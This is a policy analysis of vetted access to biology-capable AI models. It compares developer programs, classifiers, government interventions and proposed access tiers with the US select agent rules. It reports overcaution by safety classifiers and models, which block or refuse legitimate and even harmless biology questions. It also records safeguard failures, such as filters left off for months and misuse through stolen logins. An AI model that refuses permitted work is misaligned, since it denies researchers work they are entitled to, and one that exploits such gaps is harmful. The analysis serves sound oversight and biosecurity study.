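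Applicants to OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program* describe their project, biosecurity precautions and access controls in answers of up to 2,500 characters, or about 400 words. OpenAI reviews proposals as they arrive and says it gets too many to give detailed feedback on refusals, though applicants may revise and resubmit. OpenAI gives priority to teams with a clear plan for sharing their work. Sharing makes sense for public health tools, but some results might be safer unpublished, and 400 words is not much space to explain how a team would decide which results to publish.

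### Anthropic

Anyone can use Fable, the more restricted version of Anthropic's best model. But when Fable 5 launched in June 2026, its classifiers diverted almost all biology questions to a less capable Opus model. Anthropic acknowledged at the time that the safeguards were "stricter than would be ideal". The company later said the alternative was to delay the launch by weeks or months while it refined the safeguards.

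Classifiers are difficult to refine because harmful and useful research can look the same. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. For an update in August, the company rewrote the rules for what the classifier should block, asked experts to comment on them, and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, this cut diverted biology requests by about 85%. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked, so the company conceded that Fable 5 still wasn't usable for professional biology or drug development.

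An 85% cut can therefore leave biologists no better off. Suppose 10 of every 100 biology questions come from professional research, and Fable 5 diverted all 100 at launch. After the update, it would divert 15. If those 15 include all 10 research questions, biologists would see no change, while Fable 5 would divert only 5 of the 90 everyday questions (6%). In September, Anthropic said the 85% cut was in diversions of harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine, which fits this reading.

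Biologists without special access have to use Opus models for their research. On one test of scientific research tasks, Opus 5 scored 29.0% in September, compared with 52.6% for Fable 5.1. The gap has since narrowed, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports November scores of 58.7% for Opus 5.5 and 74.6% for Fable 5.2. The test isn't limited to biology, so these scores are only a rough guide to how much biologists lose by using Opus.

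The Life Sciences Verification Program, which opened in beta in September 2026, gives professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards that allow more biology work. All the other safeguards stay on. According to press accounts, a standard authorisation covers a whole team and needs renewing every year, while a high-risk one covers a single project and lasts six months.

Scientists probably gain the most in molecular design. Anthropic had Mythos 5.1 design proteins that attach to 12 biological targets, which is the first step in making many drugs. Two outside organisations tested the designs, and nearly 50% worked, compared with a typical 10–15%. One target came from Nipah virus, a Tier 1 agent, but designing a protein that might block the virus requires no registration.

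For protein design, safeguards may matter more than the choice of model. On Anthropic's protein design test, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1%, while Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off scored 82.6%. Sending a blocked request to a model as good as Opus 5.5 would therefore add little protection if that model had no safeguards of its own.

### Watching the users

Anthropic keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days by default to monitor for misuse. Under its *Usage Policy* (2026), the company can warn users it suspects of a violation, or slow, limit or cut off their access.

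Many businesses don't want a supplier to hold their data, so Anthropic worked with more than 100 customers on an alternative. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) describes a system that stores the data in cloud infrastructure the customer controls. Software still checks prompts and answers, but the customer's own staff do any human review by default.

This protects trade secrets but gives weaker protection against insiders. Like parts of select agent oversight, the arrangement relies on institutions to monitor themselves. In a small company, the person who reviews a suspicious request might sit next to the person who made it, or be the same person.

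Developers also need monitoring to catch people who bypass vetting by using a vetted biologist's stolen login. Anthropic reports that some misuse has involved stolen customer credentials, and that their use is hard to detect without watching for abnormal behaviour.

### What the government decides

Anthropic developed its verification program with the US government, which also helped enroll the first participants. The company did not explain in its September announcement whether officials screen applicants, help choose them or only give advice. This matters because the FBI can search criminal records and terrorist watchlists that a private company can't. If officials run these searches, the program is much closer to a security risk assessment than OpenAI's form is.

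The government has also decided whether anyone could use the models. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading AI models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement. But on 12 June, three days after Fable 5 launched, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

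On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations, as DIGIT reported, and Fable 5 returned to the public on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice. *Anthropic’s Ban Lift and Claude Science Launch Test the New Rules* (ERP Today) predicts that governments will increasingly decide which businesses can use which models.

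The argument is convincing for Anthropic, which could not offer Mythos 5 to anyone until officials agreed. It is weaker for the rest of the industry, because the framework is formally voluntary and a single forced withdrawal is not enough to establish a system. Still, a developer that has seen a competitor lose its two best models within days of a launch would be reluctant to refuse a government request.

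If this is licensing, it lacks most of what makes the select agent system predictable. Laboratories can look up the list of agents, the rules and the criteria for Tier 1, but in November the administration was refusing to release information about the AI framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

Secrecy is a bigger problem when the regulator has other dealings with the company. Fortune (2026) describes a long dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over limits on military use of Anthropic's models. In March, after contract talks broke down, the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk. Without published criteria, outsiders can't tell whether the June withdrawal was a reprisal. GAO had a similar worry about HHS's oversight of its own laboratories.

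Biology may not have been the main concern here. Anthropic first restricted Mythos in April because it was so good at finding software vulnerabilities. HLTH's *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that by June the users of Mythos 5 included selected biology researchers as well as the organisations securing their software with it. When one model has both hacking and biological abilities, a decision to restrict it over hacking concerns can also interrupt a drug project.

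### The programs and the select agent rules

The table compares OpenAI's and Anthropic's programs with the rules for laboratories. Anthropic's renewal periods come from press accounts.

| | Select agent rules | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of approval | The institution and each person with access | The organisation, which restricts access to approved users | A team, or a single high-risk project |
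| Check | FBI records check, inspection, and a suitability assessment for Tier 1 | Identity, affiliation, purpose and the customer's own account of its controls | Vetting by Anthropic, with an unspecified government role |
| Renewal | Every three years at most | No fixed term | Every year for teams, every six months for high-risk projects |
| Monitoring | Inspections, inventories and compulsory incident reports | Monitoring for abuse, plus reports from the customer within 24 hours | Automated checks of prompts and answers, with data kept for 30 days by default |
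| Appeal | Yes, for people the program refuses | Biodefense applicants may resubmit, without detailed feedback | Its program announcements mention none |
| Public reporting | Yearly totals of approvals, refusals, incidents and penalties | Some participants' names, no totals | Some misuse cases, no totals for applicants or refusals |

The right to appeal matters because some refusals are mistakes. In the early years of the FBI check, about one in nine refusals were. AI developers have less information than the FBI and no statute that defines who is unsuitable, so they could easily make mistakes more often. Resubmitting an application helps only if the applicant can guess why it was refused.

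Anthropic's high-risk authorisation is stricter than the select agent rules in one respect. It lasts six months, so a scientist must reapply even when nothing has changed. This gives the company regular chances to notice a problem, but a three-year project would need five renewals after the first approval.

Missing totals make it hard to judge any of these programs. Without a refusal rate, nobody outside the companies can tell whether they turn away half of all applicants or almost none. (The table leaves out biological AI tools, many of which anyone can download.)

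### Researchers who can't get in

The companies admit that their safeguards get in the way of legitimate science. OpenAI acknowledges that its safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers with beneficial projects. Anthropic knew before launching Fable 5 that biologists would find the model frustrating. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports a swift backlash in June, when AI researchers learned that Fable 5 would reroute questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity.

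These admissions are good evidence that the problem is real, since the companies have no reason to exaggerate it, but they do not measure how much research it has delayed or stopped. Researchers at least tried to measure this for the select agent rules, using surveys and comparisons of publication records, though these methods were imperfect.

These controls can have odd results. In August, Anthropic offered 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions to scientists at academic and non-profit institutions, after verifying the head of each laboratory. Its science program had mostly supported biological research until then. But Anthropic told biologists and chemists that they would still be limited to Opus-class models for now, while Fable continued to block professional biology. The new subscriptions therefore let physicists, but not biologists, use Fable for their research.

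Scientists outside the United States have had to wait longer for access. GPT-Rosalind was open only to US organisations for 148 days. In September Anthropic also limited Mythos 5.1 to a set of US organisations, though it said it was working with the government to admit more domestic and international partners quickly. Location is a crude guide to who might misuse a model. The select agent rules bar nationals of certain countries, but not everyone who works abroad.

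Small groups may find the paperwork harder than large ones do. A drug company already has a security department and can name someone to lead on insider threats. A laboratory of five people may have nobody to name except its head, who would then have to monitor their own use of the model. The select agent rules were also hardest on institutions that had to pay for compliance themselves.

The delay also used up much of closed models' advantage. For five months, no open-weight model could match Fable 5, and Anthropic opened its verification program about three months into that period, in September. Biologists who joined then got Mythos 5.1, which was newer and more capable than Fable 5. Those still waiting in November could instead download Kimi K3.1 Pro without an identity check.

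### Misuse and a gap in the filters

In September 2026, Anthropic published details of five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons. Gounder (2026) points out in *Anthropic report* that the company blocked them voluntarily and that the law offers no comparable protection.

All five cases involved scientists, some of whom might have passed a check of identity, affiliation and research purpose, because a working scientist can usually show all three. If so, monitoring would be more useful than vetting, as it seems to be for insiders in laboratories. But five cases are too few to show how common misuse is, and Anthropic can count only the cases it notices. The cases also don't prove that anyone was trying to build a weapon, because research that could support one includes a lot of ordinary microbiology.

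A month earlier, the company had disclosed that its biology classifiers had not run on exchanges with contractors for 11 months, according to *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026). About 400,000 exchanges a day went unfiltered. Most of them presumably had nothing to do with biology, so the total is a poor measure of how much harm was possible. Anthropic nonetheless downgraded its February verdict.

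The filters were missing for people the company had already given access. As with the Defense Department's anthrax shipments, strict checks on new applicants would not have prevented the failure.

Anthropic disclosed the gap in its own risk report. That compares well with Texas A&M, which reported a worker's infection only after a watchdog group had begun requesting its records. But the group could use public records laws because Texas A&M is a public university, and a watchdog group can't use them to find out what Anthropic, a private company, has left unreported.

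## Who should be registered and vetted to use biologically capable models, and how?

Most biologists who want to use a restricted model should face only a quick check of who they are and where they work. The few who need the most dangerous capabilities should be fully vetted, with a criminal records search and an assessment by their own institution. Experience with the select agent program provides good support for registering institutions, each with a named responsible official, but much weaker support for relying on background checks, so developers also need to monitor users after granting them access.

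Vetting works only where someone controls access, and few biological AI tools have any controls. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a survey of 375 such tools, of which only 3% had any safeguards.

### How many people need full vetting?

Suppose 100,000 scientists want access to restricted biological capabilities, and 2% of them need the top tier. Full vetting costs $2,000 a person, about what it can cost for Tier 1 laboratory staff, and a basic check of identity and affiliation costs $50. The 2% and the $50 are guesses.

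| | Full vetting for everyone | Full vetting for 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Basic checks | – | $5 million |
| Full vetting | $200 million | $4 million |
| Total | $200 million | $9 million |

If 10% needed the top tier, the second option would still cost only $25 million. It would also be much faster. At the select agent program's 2024 approval rate, vetting 100,000 people would take about 24 years, and vetting 2,000 would take about six months. If each scientist costs $6,000 a month and is 10% less productive while waiting, a one-month wait would also cost $60 million for 100,000 people and $1.2 million for 2,000.

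But the other 98,000 people get a check that almost any working scientist would pass. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), written for the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), describes four levels of checking.

| Who gets access | What the reviewer checks |
|---|---|
| Anyone | Nothing |
| Identifiable, legitimate users | An email address or phone number, and affiliation with a relevant institution or group |
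| The same, with a reason to use the tool | Identity documents or a video call, and signs of belonging to the scientific community, such as publications |
| The same, with a specific project | Project plans, backed by funding documents, institutional oversight or a colleague who knows the plans |

People who use a tool through an API face a check one level lighter than people who download it, because the host can monitor them.

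None of these levels includes a search of criminal records. The stricter ones would probably have stopped Larry Wayne Harris, whose "laboratory" was his home. Bruce Ivins, the Army microbiologist whom the FBI blames for the anthrax letters, would have passed all of them. Cheap checks can therefore keep out a crude impostor, and they give the people who monitor an account the user's real name. One case on each side is thin evidence, but the select agent record contains little else on this point.

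### Registering institutions

Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026), in *Know Your Scientist*, propose three layers of protection for biological AI tools, modelled on the rules that banks follow against money laundering:

1. A researcher applies through their institution, which confirms their identity, role and purpose and checks government lists of sanctioned people. The company or group that hosts the tool decides which institutions to trust.
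2. Software compares the tool's designs with known pathogens and hazardous functions. If it flags a design that the researcher's stated purpose doesn't explain, a person reviews it.
3. The host looks for patterns over time that don't fit the stated purpose, and a person decides whether to suspend access.

For example, someone developing a flu vaccine could generate sequences that resemble viral proteins and continue after a review, while someone who had said they were studying mitochondria would have to answer harder questions about the same sequences.

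The select agent record best supports the first layer, because registration lets the government find out who holds anthrax bacteria. If each institution had a responsible official for AI, the developer and the police would similarly know whom to call about a strange pattern of requests.

The Federal Select Agent Program is a poor precedent for leaving decisions about individuals to institutions, though Feldman and colleagues use it as one. Under the U.S. Code, an institution decides who has a legitimate need for access, but it must send their names to the government and deny access to anyone the Attorney General identifies as a restricted person. This requirement supports adding a government check for the top tier. Feldman and colleagues do suggest federal vetting for the riskiest models, as a later and more difficult step.

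Institutions are also unreliable at policing their own staff. The Army never called Ivins's psychiatrist, and Texas A&M University kept quiet about a worker's infection for over a year. Under the three-layer scheme, an institution that repeatedly vouches for problem users could lose access for all its staff, which encourages it to vet people carefully but also to hide misuse. Developers should therefore punish concealment much more severely than misuse that an institution reports itself. The Texas A&M case and the prosecution of Thomas Butler, which began when he reported missing vials, make this approach plausible but don't prove that it would work.

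Feldman and colleagues expect a one-time request to add little burden. That is realistic if the institution only has to confirm that someone works there. If it has to vouch for the person's intentions, with everyone's access at stake, it will probably involve its lawyers and personnel department, as institutions did for Tier 1.

### Checking the purpose

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, by Google DeepMind researchers Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), describes a review of both the applicant and the project. The developer first decides which uses justify access to dual-use capabilities and asks applicants for a statement of intended use. It then checks each applicant's government ID and past queries, and searches for the applicant in terrorist lists and news coverage. After approval, it keeps comparing the user's requests with the statement. The paper presents these steps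 as options for developers and does not report that Google uses them.

Asking users to state their purpose makes monitoring more informative, since a request that is routine for one project may be bizarre for another. But it could also recreate one of the most tedious parts of the select agent system. In 2024, registered laboratories needed 551 approvals for changes to the description of their work, or more than two per institution. For most users, a developer should ask only for a broad field of research. That would spare them frequent updates, but it would also make it easier for a dishonest user to conceal misuse.

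Narrow descriptions make more sense in the top tier. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a proposal for giving cybersecurity defenders better access to AI, suggests that approval could last only until the defender finishes a particular task. A biologist with a single risky project could have the same arrangement.

Shah and colleagues also suggest checking a user's permission only when they try to use a restricted capability. Everyone could then use the model for ordinary work, and people would apply for vetting only if they ran into the restriction. This would keep applications down, provided the software can recognise restricted requests.

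### People without an institution

Feldman and colleagues would let an institution sponsor an independent researcher, vet them and take responsibility for what they do. Select agent laboratories have had a similar arrangement for visiting scientists, but several ended or drastically cut their visitor programs because of the cost and liability. Universities may be just as reluctant to sponsor independent researchers. Feldman and colleagues would treat a refusal to sponsor someone as a sign of risk, but an institution could easily refuse because its lawyers are cautious.

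It might be better for a public body or nonprofit to register independent researchers and small companies directly. For a fee, it could also provide a responsible official shared by many of them, since the founder of a one-person company would otherwise be supervising themselves. A person should read each of these applications, because automated checks are likely to favour people with publications and a university address. Carter and Butchello would accept a reasonable explanation from applicants who lack the usual credentials.

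The select agent record shows why these people need a separate route, but not whether this route would work. NTI could test it, since Yassif reported in early 2026 that NTI planned to develop a platform to demonstrate managed access.

### Approval that carries over

By March 2004 the FBI had found more than 1,300 duplicate records in the databases of people seeking access to select agents. According to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *Inspection of the FBI's Security Risk Assessment Program* (2005), people who had already applied were sending new applications after changing jobs or names. The Defense Department asked to exempt 400 staff with security clearances from the FBI check, but the government refused because the law did not allow it. The refusal also had some practical merit, because the check covered databases that clearance investigations did not routinely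 search.

Scientists can now take their FBI approval to a new institution, but they generally can't transfer an institution's own vetting. The evidence that repeated vetting discourages collaboration is fairly strong, though it comes mostly from interviews. Approval to use AI models should therefore separate the facts that stay the same from those that change. A check of identity and criminal records could be valid for three years with every AI provider. A new employer would then confirm only the person's job and purpose, and access would end as soon as the person left that employer.

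Feldman and colleagues recommend that hosts share a list of excluded users, so that someone who loses access to one tool can't move to another. This is sensible for proven misuse, but a false accusation at one host would shut a scientist out of the others too. Hosts should record the reason for each exclusion and remove anyone who wins an appeal from the shared list.

### Deadlines

The FBI's first year of checks shows how a backlog can build up. By the regulatory deadline in November 2003, it had received 9,720 applications, only 11% of them by the April due date. About 41% were missing information or had illegible fingerprints. Two weeks before the deadline, the FBI replaced 18 experienced temporary staff with nine permanent ones, which cut its capacity from about 1,200 checks a month to 500.

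That left 3,855 applications pending. The government had to grant provisional access to people whose paperwork was complete so that important laboratories could keep working. By June 2004, the backlog was down to 401, and the FBI was routinely meeting its 45-day goal.

Other parts of the program have met published targets. In 2024 the Federal Select Agent Program issued all 197 of its final inspection reports within 30 business days, taking 16 on average, but two applications for registration had been waiting since 2019. The comparison is only suggestive, because registration also depends on how quickly the applicant prepares its laboratory.

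AI developers should publish a time limit for deciding on applications, counted from when an application is complete, and use online forms that reject incomplete ones. The basic check should take days. Raschka estimates that closed models are only about three months ahead of open-weight ones. A 45-day wait would use up half of that lead, so it is tolerable only for the top tier, and only if the approval also covers later models.

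### Refusals and appeals

By December 2004 the FBI had cleared 11,830 people and designated 72 as restricted persons. Twenty of the 72 appealed and six won, at least one of them after losing an earlier appeal. At the same rate, full vetting of 100,000 scientists would produce about 50 successful appeals. Some of the six may have won because a court had since erased a conviction, in which case the FBI had made no mistake. Other people with good grounds may never have appealed.

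Under eCFR's *§ 73.20 Administrative review*, an institution has 30 days to appeal a refused registration, and an individual has 180 days to appeal denied access. The appeal must state its factual basis, which is difficult for anyone who doesn't know why they were refused. People refused access to select agents can at least read the possible grounds in published law. AI developers should publish their criteria, tell each refused applicant which one they failed, and have someone who did not make the original decision review any appeal.

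The case for allowing appeals is strong, because some refusals were reversed even under narrow legal criteria. Yet Feldman and colleagues let each host decide how to handle appeals and how long reviews take, and Shah and colleagues cover neither in their account of access review.

One objection to giving reasons for a refusal is that they help dishonest applicants do better next time. A developer can limit this by naming the criterion the applicant failed without explaining how it found the problem. For example, the message "We could not confirm your employer" lets an honest applicant correct the problem without revealing much to an impostor.

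A more basic objection is that private companies would decide who can do certain kinds of science. A developer could favour its largest customers or refuse a critic. Chan and colleagues found no binding regime for verifying who gets access to models. A government gatekeeper would have more legitimacy, but the secret rules behind the withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June 2026 are discouraging. Applicants should at least be able to make a final appeal to someone independent of the company.

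### Foreign scientists

The select agent statute bars nationals of only a few countries, but vetting delays affect other foreign scientists too. The FBI relies on immigration authorities for visa records, and a missing birth certificate or registration number could add weeks or months to a check. Some laboratories stopped hiring foreigners because they couldn't wait that long, although nobody had determined that those people were dangerous.

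If a government or developer wants to exclude certain nationalities, it should say so openly. All other foreign applicants should have the same deadline as domestic ones. When foreign records don't arrive in time, the reviewer could grant a lower tier of access with closer monitoring while the search continues. The provisional access of 2003 is a rough precedent. There is good evidence that delay excludes people, but nobody has measured how much risk provisional access adds.

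Some foreign scientists may not want to apply to an American authority. Carter and Butchello mention that international users could find it difficult to join a platform run by a US national laboratory or another government body. A trusted organisation in the scientist's own country could do the basic checks.

### Laboratories that can't pass on the cost

The cost of select agent security was hardest on public health and veterinary laboratories, which had no clients to charge for it. AI vetting could favour rich institutions in the same way, and they would already have an advantage because reviewers recognise their names. Carter and Butchello found that measures of legitimacy are often biased against newer and poorer organisations, particularly in the Global South.

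Governments should therefore pay for vetting at laboratories that cannot pass on the cost. In the example above, checking 100,000 scientists would cost $9 million in total, plus staff time at their institutions. The evidence for subsidies is moderate. People told interviewers that cost had driven their decisions, but institutions that covered their own costs did not leave noticeably faster after 2015.

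Carter and Butchello also want research funders to offer cheap or free computing to developers who manage access properly. Academic developers may need this even more than users do, because a university group with high staff turnover would struggle to keep vetting users for years.

### Verified users who misuse their access

Ivins had worked at the Army's institute for about 21 years when the anthrax letters were mailed. A check at the start of a career cannot show what someone will do two decades later. *BioTIER* (2026), a test of whether AI models refuse dangerous biology requests, points out that developers would have to verify users' intentions as well as their identities. It recommends keeping some material about high-consequence select agents restricted even for verified researchers.

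Developers need to keep monitoring users after approving them. Shah and colleagues suggest looking for sudden increases in use, connections from unexpected places and changes in who owns an account. They would also penalise users who let unauthorised people into their accounts.

Many people who lend an account will probably do it for convenience. A new postdoctoral researcher who has waited two months for approval may borrow a colleague's login. Select agent laboratories let unapproved people in with a constant escort, and an AI developer could similarly let them use a model with an approved colleague present and both names in the log. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) recommends physical security keys for access to some sensitive data, which are harder to share than passwords, though people can still lend them.

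Misuse is hardest to catch when it looks like the person's job. A malicious vaccine researcher could have a good explanation for nearly every request. Feldman and colleagues admit that slow, careful misuse is hard to detect and that no access system fully solves the problem. The pathogen record is strong evidence that entry checks are not enough, but weaker evidence that monitoring catches what they miss, because there is no public case of monitoring stopping an attack. Monitoring may work better for AI developers, because they can log every request.

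### Developers' own staff

An employee who can copy a model's weights or use a version without safeguards has more power to misuse the model than any customer. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) warns that people inside AI companies could use advanced internal models to develop biological weapons.

In a select agent laboratory, a cleaner who could open the freezer where the agents are stored needs the same approval as a scientist. Similarly, engineers and contractors who can reach the weights or an unfiltered model should pass at least the same check as top-tier customers. Otherwise, a contractor could get more access after an ordinary job interview than a university virologist gets after a two-month investigation.

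Limiting what staff can do is probably more effective than trying to predict who will misuse their access. Shah and colleagues recommend giving people access to model weights only while they need it, and having a dedicated team monitor how they use it. A developer could also require two people to approve any copying of weights. Scientists opposed a similar two-person rule for select agents mainly because small laboratories lacked the staff, but a large AI company would not have that problem.

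For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and other fields what would do most to protect AI systems. Their agenda includes personnel vetting adapted to sensitive AI capabilities, but vetting is not among the ten priorities that scored highest for importance. Two of those ten are forms of hardware that protects model weights from theft. Several contributors work for security companies that could profit from the paper's advice, but this ranking fits the record of pathogen regulation, in which the value of vetting is hard to demonstrate.

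### Who should hold the identity data?

The Federal Select Agent Program's national database records who holds which agents. It helps the police trace a pathogen, but it would also be useful to a spy or thief. A database of AI users could cover far more people. If it also contained their requests, it could reveal unpublished research.

| Who holds the data | Main advantage | What could go wrong |
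|---|---|---|
| The developer | Can easily connect a person with suspicious requests | One breach exposes both identities and research |
| The user's institution | Already has staff records | It may hide problems, or have weak security |
| The government | Can search criminal and terrorist records | It may use the data for other purposes, and foreign users may stay away |
| An independent body | Can serve many developers | One breach affects the users of all of them |

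It is probably safest to store users' identities separately from their requests. An independent body could check identity documents, and the government could search criminal records for applicants to the top tier. The developer would receive only a code, a tier and an expiry date for each user, and would store requests under the code. It could ask for a user's name if it had documented grounds for suspicion.

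The FBI check already works a little like this, because applicants send their forms straight to the FBI and the program receives the result. Until August 2004 the forms went through CDC or APHIS first, and the FBI reported that removing this step shortened processing times. Nobody seems to have studied whether the change also made applicants more candid.

Splitting the data would not protect users from a government that can demand both halves. One of Carter and Butchello's interviewees thought some scientists would hesitate to identify themselves for fear that their research interests could make them targets for funding cuts or intimidation. Shah and colleagues suggest screening an applicant's past queries, which could make this worse, because biologists who expect a reviewer to read their queries may avoid asking about dangerous pathogens at all. Screening only the queries that the safeguards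 had already flagged would expose much less of a scientist's work.

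## How should access tiers, monitoring and outside oversight work?

Access to a biological capability should depend on how much it measurably helps with harmful tasks and on what the user wants it for. Developers should log how people use the most dangerous capabilities, and inspectors whom the developers did not choose should check the logs. Experience with pathogen regulation supports having tiers and independent inspectors, but it gives little guidance on where to set the boundaries between tiers.

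### From one list to tiers

Until 2012 the same security rules covered every select agent. The National Research Council's *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2009) argued that a single list of more than 80 agents drew attention away from the most dangerous ones, which may have made the country less secure. It also pointed out that research on an agent faced no special security rules until the agent was listed, and then faced all of them.

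The government introduced Tier 1 in 2012. This solved only part of the problem, because about half of registered entities hold a Tier 1 agent and the rules for the other agents barely loosened. An AI program should therefore limit its top tier to few capabilities and few users, and it should remove restrictions from the lower tiers when it adds them to the top one.

A developer could use four tiers:

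| Tier | What tests show | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Little or no uplift compared with the internet and free models | Anyone |
| Verified | Uplift on methods that many biologists need but that could also help an attacker | People with a confirmed identity and employer |
| Project | Significant uplift on a step towards a weapon that could kill many people | Fully vetted people, for one approved project |
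| Closed | Help that is useful mainly for causing harm | Only people who test the safeguards |

The same capability can be more dangerous in one setting than in another. Chan and colleagues rate protein design as a moderate risk by itself, but a higher one if the user can also order synthetic DNA or let an AI agent run experiments. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) proposes scoring each system on its capability, its autonomy, the field it serves, and its purpose and safety record, then assigning the highest tier that any of these scores indicates. A harmless stated purpose could not lower the tier, which is sensible because anyone can state one. Within the Project tier, though, the purpose should decide which capabilities the developer switches on.

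### Moving a capability up or down

A capability should move up a tier if a trial shows that it helps people with a harmful task, if the model gains control of laboratory equipment, or if someone seriously misuses it. It should move down if a later trial finds no such effect or if a new defence makes the harm easier to manage. The National Research Council similarly noted that pathogens become less useful as weapons once there is an effective vaccine or treatment.

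The hardest case is a capability that an open-weight model already offers. Restricting it on an API mostly inconveniences scientists, because an attacker can download the open-weight model. But some people will misuse whichever model is most convenient, and an API keeps a record of what they did. A reasonable compromise is to move the capability from the Project tier to the Verified tier, but not to the Open tier.

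Good trials are slow. The largest laboratory trial of AI models took eight weeks, and open-weight models trail closed ones by only about three months. A developer should therefore use quicker tests to assign a provisional tier before release, then revise it when trial results arrive.

Toh and Jain compare three options for who should assign tiers. Developers can do it quickly, but nobody verifies their decisions. Regulators have more authority but are slow and tend to use crude thresholds. Toh and Jain prefer the third option, an independent body such as a national AI safety institute.

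An independent body could still be slow, so it would help to let developers move a capability to a stricter tier immediately. The move would lapse unless the body confirmed it within 30 days. A move to a looser tier would need the body's approval first, because developers earn more when more people can use their models. The body would have 30 days for that decision too, about a third of the current lag. By comparison, the last full review of the select agent list took nearly five years.

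When a capability moves to a higher tier, people already using it should normally keep access for a couple of months, with closer monitoring, while they apply for that tier. Otherwise the change could stop a project immediately.

### Three proposals

NTI's framework, by Carter and Butchello, sorts biological AI tools into four risk levels. They give an example of each:

1. A tool that predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules.
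2. A general model trained on many kinds of proteins or genomes, but without laboratory validation.
3. A tool that redesigns a virus used in gene therapy so that it can evade existing immunity.
4. A model trained on the genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with new experiments.

A tool may belong at a higher level if its developers used new experimental data, it can produce designs unlike anything in nature, or it works across many organisms. These are plausible warning signs, but the levels are based on expert judgement rather than tests of how much each tool would help an attacker. Organisations that had tried or considered managing access told Carter and Butchello that they often had to judge risks case by case, with little guidance.

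Bloomfield, Black and colleagues (2026), in *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, an article in *Science*, would restrict the data that developers use to train such tools. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, by some of the same researchers, sets out five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs):

| Level | Data | Main control |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Almost all biological data | None required |
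| BDL-1 | Genetic sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access, with logs and download limits |
| BDL-2 | Traits of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals, such as which species they infect | Verified identity |
| BDL-3 | What makes human viruses spread, cause severe disease or resist immunity and treatment | Approval of each use |
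| BDL-4 | Variants of potential pandemic viruses that are worse than the natural ones | Screening of users in advance |

At the top two levels, scientists would work in a "trusted research environment", bringing their code to the data and taking out only checked results. England's OpenSAFELY already handles health records this way, but nobody has shown that such a system can support the training of very large AI models.

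There is some evidence that restricting data works. Two large biological models, ESM3 and Evo 2, did worse on tasks involving viruses when their developers left out viral data. But the levels are based on the assumption that experiments on what viruses do are more useful for training than genetic sequences alone, and some models already predict how well a virus will thrive from its sequence. If predicting from sequences proves generally successful, the levels will need redrawing. The proposal covers only new data, so data that is already public would stay public. In Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026), Jassi Pannu, who worked on both papers, argued that legitimate researchers should have access but that nobody should post such data where people can download it anonymously.

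*BioTIER* sorts 542 questions that people might ask a chatbot into three groups. The first group has 249 questions on a narrow set of topics that could contribute to a catastrophe, and a model should refuse these for everyone except people testing the safeguards. Another 149 cover dual-use research, which verified scientists should be able to discuss. The other 144 are harmless, and a model should always answer them.

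The benchmark tested 52 models as an ordinary user would encounter them. The most permissive model refused 5.6% of the questions in the first two groups. The strictest refused 96.4%, but it also refused almost a quarter of the harmless questions. Three of the four models retested in July 2026 had changed substantially since May. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 45.5% of the risky questions in May and 73.5% in July, with almost no change on the harmless ones, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 dropped from 67.2% to 52.3%. An access tier based on a single test could be out of date within weeks.

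These results don't show whether the split between the first two groups works in practice, because none of the tests used a verified scientist's account. The tests also recorded only whether a model answered, not whether the answer was correct or useful.

### Where the proposals disagree

The three proposals mostly fit together, since NTI's framework covers tools, the BDL proposal covers data and BioTIER covers answers. They disagree most about the top tier. NTI's framework would let a verified scientist with a specific project download a level 4 model. The BDL proposal would keep models trained on the most hazardous data inside the secure environment. BioTIER's top set is off limits even to verified scientists.

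The BDL proposal is more convincing on downloads, because a developer can't monitor a copy on someone else's computer. NTI's interviewees had a good reason for wanting downloads, since other scientists need the full model to check published results. Those scientists could do most of the checking inside a secure environment, though it would be slower and more expensive.

The proposals can also treat the same work very differently. All the restricted BDL categories concern viruses, so data on the anthrax bacterium would be BDL-0 and freely available. BioTIER also includes risky questions about bacteria and toxins, and it labels those that involve select agents. For the gene therapy tool, BDL may be the stricter proposal. NTI rates the tool as only a medium risk, and anyone with a confirmed identity and affiliation could use it through an API. But the virus it redesigns infects people, so data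 on how that virus evades immunity could count as BDL-3, where each use needs approval.

The two proposals also differ in who decides. NTI leaves decisions largely to developers and the platforms that host their tools. The BDL proposal would have Congress create an independent Pathogen Data Board, with guaranteed deadlines, appeals, and rules that also bind privately funded scientists. It would lift restrictions on data about any pathogen causing a major outbreak, which would speed up the response but release the data permanently. For AI models, approving users faster during an outbreak would be safer than lifting restrictions, because a developer can withdraw access when the outbreak ends.

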